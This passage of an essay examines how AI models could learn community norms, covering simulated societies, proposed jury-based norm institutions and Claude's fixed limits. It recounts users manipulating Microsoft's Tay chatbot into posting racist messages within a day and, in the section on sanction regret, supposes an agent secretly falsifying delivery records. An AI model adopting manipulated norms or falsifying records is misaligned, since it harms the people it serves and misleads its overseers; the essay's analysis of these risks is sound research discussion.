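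Moderators are a small and powerful part of a community, so their decisions can differ from what most members want. Those decisions also cover only what people write online. Records of complaints or disciplinary hearings would cover more of life, but they contain private information and usually concern serious breaches, so they would leave out most minor ones.

### Practice in simulated societies

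A model could instead practise responding to sanctions before it meets real people. Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues built agents for this in simple computer-game worlds, described in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2023). In one world, all the agents gained if the group planted mostly one colour of berry, but each had an incentive to eat berries and leave the planting to others.

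Every agent could see every sanction. Each agent used this record to train its own classifier, a program that predicts whether the group would approve or disapprove of a behaviour. The agent then received a small extra reward for punishing behaviour its classifier marked as disapproved, and a small penalty for punishing behaviour it marked as approved. As agents began to punish the same things, the classifiers' predictions became more certain, which made the agents' punishments even more alike. Shared norms emerged without anyone programming them in, and under some conditions they made the group better off.

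This makes sanctions public, unlike the ratings in RLHF. However, the researchers built the agents to prefer punishing as the group does, whether the group's norms are good or bad. The agents also had no language, so they couldn't ask why a behaviour drew disapproval.

In *Training Socially Aligned Language Models on Simulated Social Interactions* (2023), Ruibo Liu and colleagues simulated a society of language models. One model answers a question, its neighbours rate and criticise the answer, and the first model revises it. The researchers trained a small model on the drafts, criticisms and revisions. It did better than models trained with several standard methods on tests of helpful and harmless answers, and was harder to talk into giving harmful ones.

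The neighbours had learned their norms from text and ratings, so they could hardly pass on a norm that text leaves out. The small model may have gained practice at using criticism. The method resembles Claude rewriting its own advice, except that the criticism comes from other models.

In later work, models pursue goals in conversation with one another, such as agreeing on a price or persuading a friend. *SOTOPIA-π* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) trained a small model on its more successful conversations, as judged by GPT-4. The model came close to GPT-4 at reaching its goals, but GPT-4 rated the trained models more favourably than people did. *Sotopia-RL* (2025) rewards each remark separately, partly for its effect on the relationship between the speakers. These rewards also come from a language model, which may miss social discomfort that a person present would notice.

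Li and colleagues trained a small model more directly for normative competence in NormGym, but it improved only modestly. Training larger models in far more communities with conflicting norms might help. No single rule would help in all of them, so a model could do well consistently only by learning how sanctions work in general. It could still learn habits that work in simulations but fail among people, who sanction much less predictably.

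### Asking what a group currently enforces

Wynn and colleagues argue that norms change too fast, and vary too much between communities, for knowledge from pretraining to keep up. If so, even good training before release would leave a model out of date. In an interview for Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Hadfield describes how people on a bus learn from others' reactions to bad language, or to someone who doesn't give up his seat. She says models get no such live reactions, but an unsure model might consult other models or assemble "a little jury".

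Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell develop this idea in their paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their example is an AI agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer. The retailer has told it to consider price, quality and reliability. A local politician urges the agent to drop a supplier who opposed his re-election. A salesperson insults a racial group in an email. A supplier who has been delivering late offers to pay money into the agent's own crypto wallet. The instructions don't settle any of these cases, and the agent deals with too many suppliers for anyone to check every decision.

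One proposal is to create new bodies called Model Specification Institutions. A trade association, city or state would choose members by a public procedure, much as courts select jurors, instead of leaving the choice to AI developers. The members would agree on written standards. Retailers, for instance, might agree that their agents won't yield to political pressure when choosing suppliers. The institution would then produce example decisions and a reward model for developers to use in training.

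The institution would also answer questions while an agent is working. The agent could look up whether a court order is valid. If it needs to know whether a salesperson's insults are grounds for dropping a supplier, the institution could ask a human jury, or use a program that predicts the jury's verdict and is regularly checked against real ones. Certificates would show which standards an agent meets, and reputation records would show how it has behaved.

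Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell also want AI agents to help enforce norms, for example by refusing to deal with firms that flout the law. Businesses now behave well partly because others might otherwise stop trading with them. This pressure would weaken if AI agents replaced those trading partners and dealt with firms regardless of their conduct.

The paper defines success formally. Let *θ* be the norms and sanctions in force in a community. An agent is *ε* normatively competent if, across the communities it might join, it scores within *ε* of an agent that knows *θ* from the start. Suppose a community has three rules that a newcomer can learn only by breaking them, and each breach lowers its score by 5. Then *ε* can't be below 15 for that community. If the agent can ask about the rules first, *ε* can fall almost to zero.

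Normative compliance has a separate measure, sanction regret. It counts how many more punishable actions an agent takes than it would if it followed the community's rules, whether or not anyone punishes them. Later actions count for less. An agent that falsified ten delivery records without being caught could be perfectly competent by the first definition, but its sanction regret would be close to 10. To calculate this, someone would have to discover the falsified records, and the breaches the measure is meant to count are the hardest to discover.

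The paper reports no experiments with such institutions, but Hadfield's research on people bears on how to design them. In fieldwork with the Turkana in Kenya, her team asked whether people would help enforce a decision by the elders. People felt less obliged to help if the elders had broken their own rule of announcing the meeting in every village. So if people think an institution chose its jurors unfairly, it might give agents rulings that nobody else follows.

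In another study, Hadfield and colleagues showed people pictures of clothing. People who judged whether an outfit broke a rule against short sleeves were less likely to say yes than people who judged only whether it had short sleeves. So a program meant to predict juries' decisions should be trained on judgments from people who know they are applying a rule.

An agent also has to realise that there is a question to ask. Models in the simulated homes often missed that a norm applied at all, and an institution that only answers queries can't help a model that doesn't know to ask. A care home also won't convene a jury over something as minor as its armchairs. For everyday norms, training models to recognise when they are unsure and ask a colleague would be more useful.

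### What Tay learned from Twitter

A model that learns from a community can also learn bad behaviour from it. On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that was supposed to learn from conversations with young Americans on Twitter. Within a day it was posting racist and antisemitic messages, and the company took it offline. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, apologised and said some users had coordinated an attack on a weakness the company had overlooked.

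Users produced some of the worst messages by telling Tay to repeat their words, which has little to do with learning norms. Microsoft didn't publish enough detail to show how much of the rest was learning. But most of Tay's input clearly came from whoever chose to talk to it, and the people who wanted to corrupt it had a strong reason to talk to it a lot. Many other people were appalled, and their disapproval reached Microsoft, which withdrew the chatbot, but had no comparable effect on Tay itself.

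The other methods have similar weaknesses. A group could flood a rating project or pack a jury, and the moderators of a hateful forum leave records of hateful decisions. The problem can also arise without malice. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that if a survey participant thinks men have more right to jobs than women, their method produces replies defending that view.

### Fixed limits and local norms

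The usual answer is to fix some limits everywhere and let a model adapt to local norms within them. Claude's constitution is a current example. Rozenshtein (2026), in the legal publication Lawfare, describes its hierarchy, with Anthropic as the final authority, then the businesses that build on Claude, then their users. A business can adapt Claude to its needs, and a user can adapt it further, but neither can remove Anthropic's limits.

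Limits protect a model only on the topics they cover. Microsoft had prepared safe replies for Tay on some sensitive topics, and users attacked it on others. It is also hard to decide which norms to hold fixed, because people disagree about which rules concern harm, as they did about the widow who ate fish. If everyone agreed with Turiel, developers could fix the rules against harm and let models adapt to conventions. Any community could then teach a model when people should take off their shoes, but none could teach it to help poison someone.

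Equality between men and women is a harder case for developers. The models Agarwal and colleagues trained hardly moved towards their countries' views on it, possibly because earlier safety training limited the change. The researchers ask whether a closer match would represent a culture faithfully or reproduce a harmful bias. A model that only answers questions can partly avoid this choice by describing a country's views accurately without defending them, but an agent that shortlists job applicants can't, because it has to decide how to treat the women who apply.

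Fixed limits also do little about ordinary bad norms. Developers usually forbid catastrophes outright, but not things like answering a call bell slowly. A model that followed local norms whenever its limits allowed would therefore learn to be slow on the ward where staff mock promptness. It would need some moral judgement of its own to reject bad norms that the limits permit, and training on reasons might strengthen that judgement.

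Some developers may prefer to keep all of a model's values fixed, and they have a good case. They test a model before release, and if its values change afterwards, the results no longer describe it. A fault in a fixed model is also easier to find, because it appears wherever people use that model. If every workplace has taught its copy different values, someone has to look for faults in each copy.

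Fixed values needn't prevent a model from learning local norms, either. When the care worker hears that the armchair is Mr Harris's, she learns a fact but doesn't need a new value, because she already cares about not upsetting him. Similarly, a doctor who moves abroad can learn how people there like to be told bad news and still hold the same view about whether patients should consent to surgery.

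Hadfield objects that developers can't write values down as a fixed truth. In the interview, she says that "they are the equilibrium", meaning that they come from how the members of a group interact, so they can change. A developer who had fixed a model's values in 1950 would probably have built in views about women's work and homosexuality that many users now reject.

However, that is a better argument against keeping values fixed permanently than against keeping them fixed between versions. Anthropic has replaced an earlier constitution with a longer one, and a developer can consult people and run tests before making such a change. Tay's users changed its behavior in less than a day without anyone's permission.

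A cautious arrangement would let an agent learn about each workplace by keeping written notes, but only its developer could change its values, and only in a new version that the developer had tested. The agent would record whose chair is whose, and people could correct the notes. On the ward where staff answer the bell slowly, however, the staff would see nothing wrong with the notes, so the residents would need to be able to read them too.
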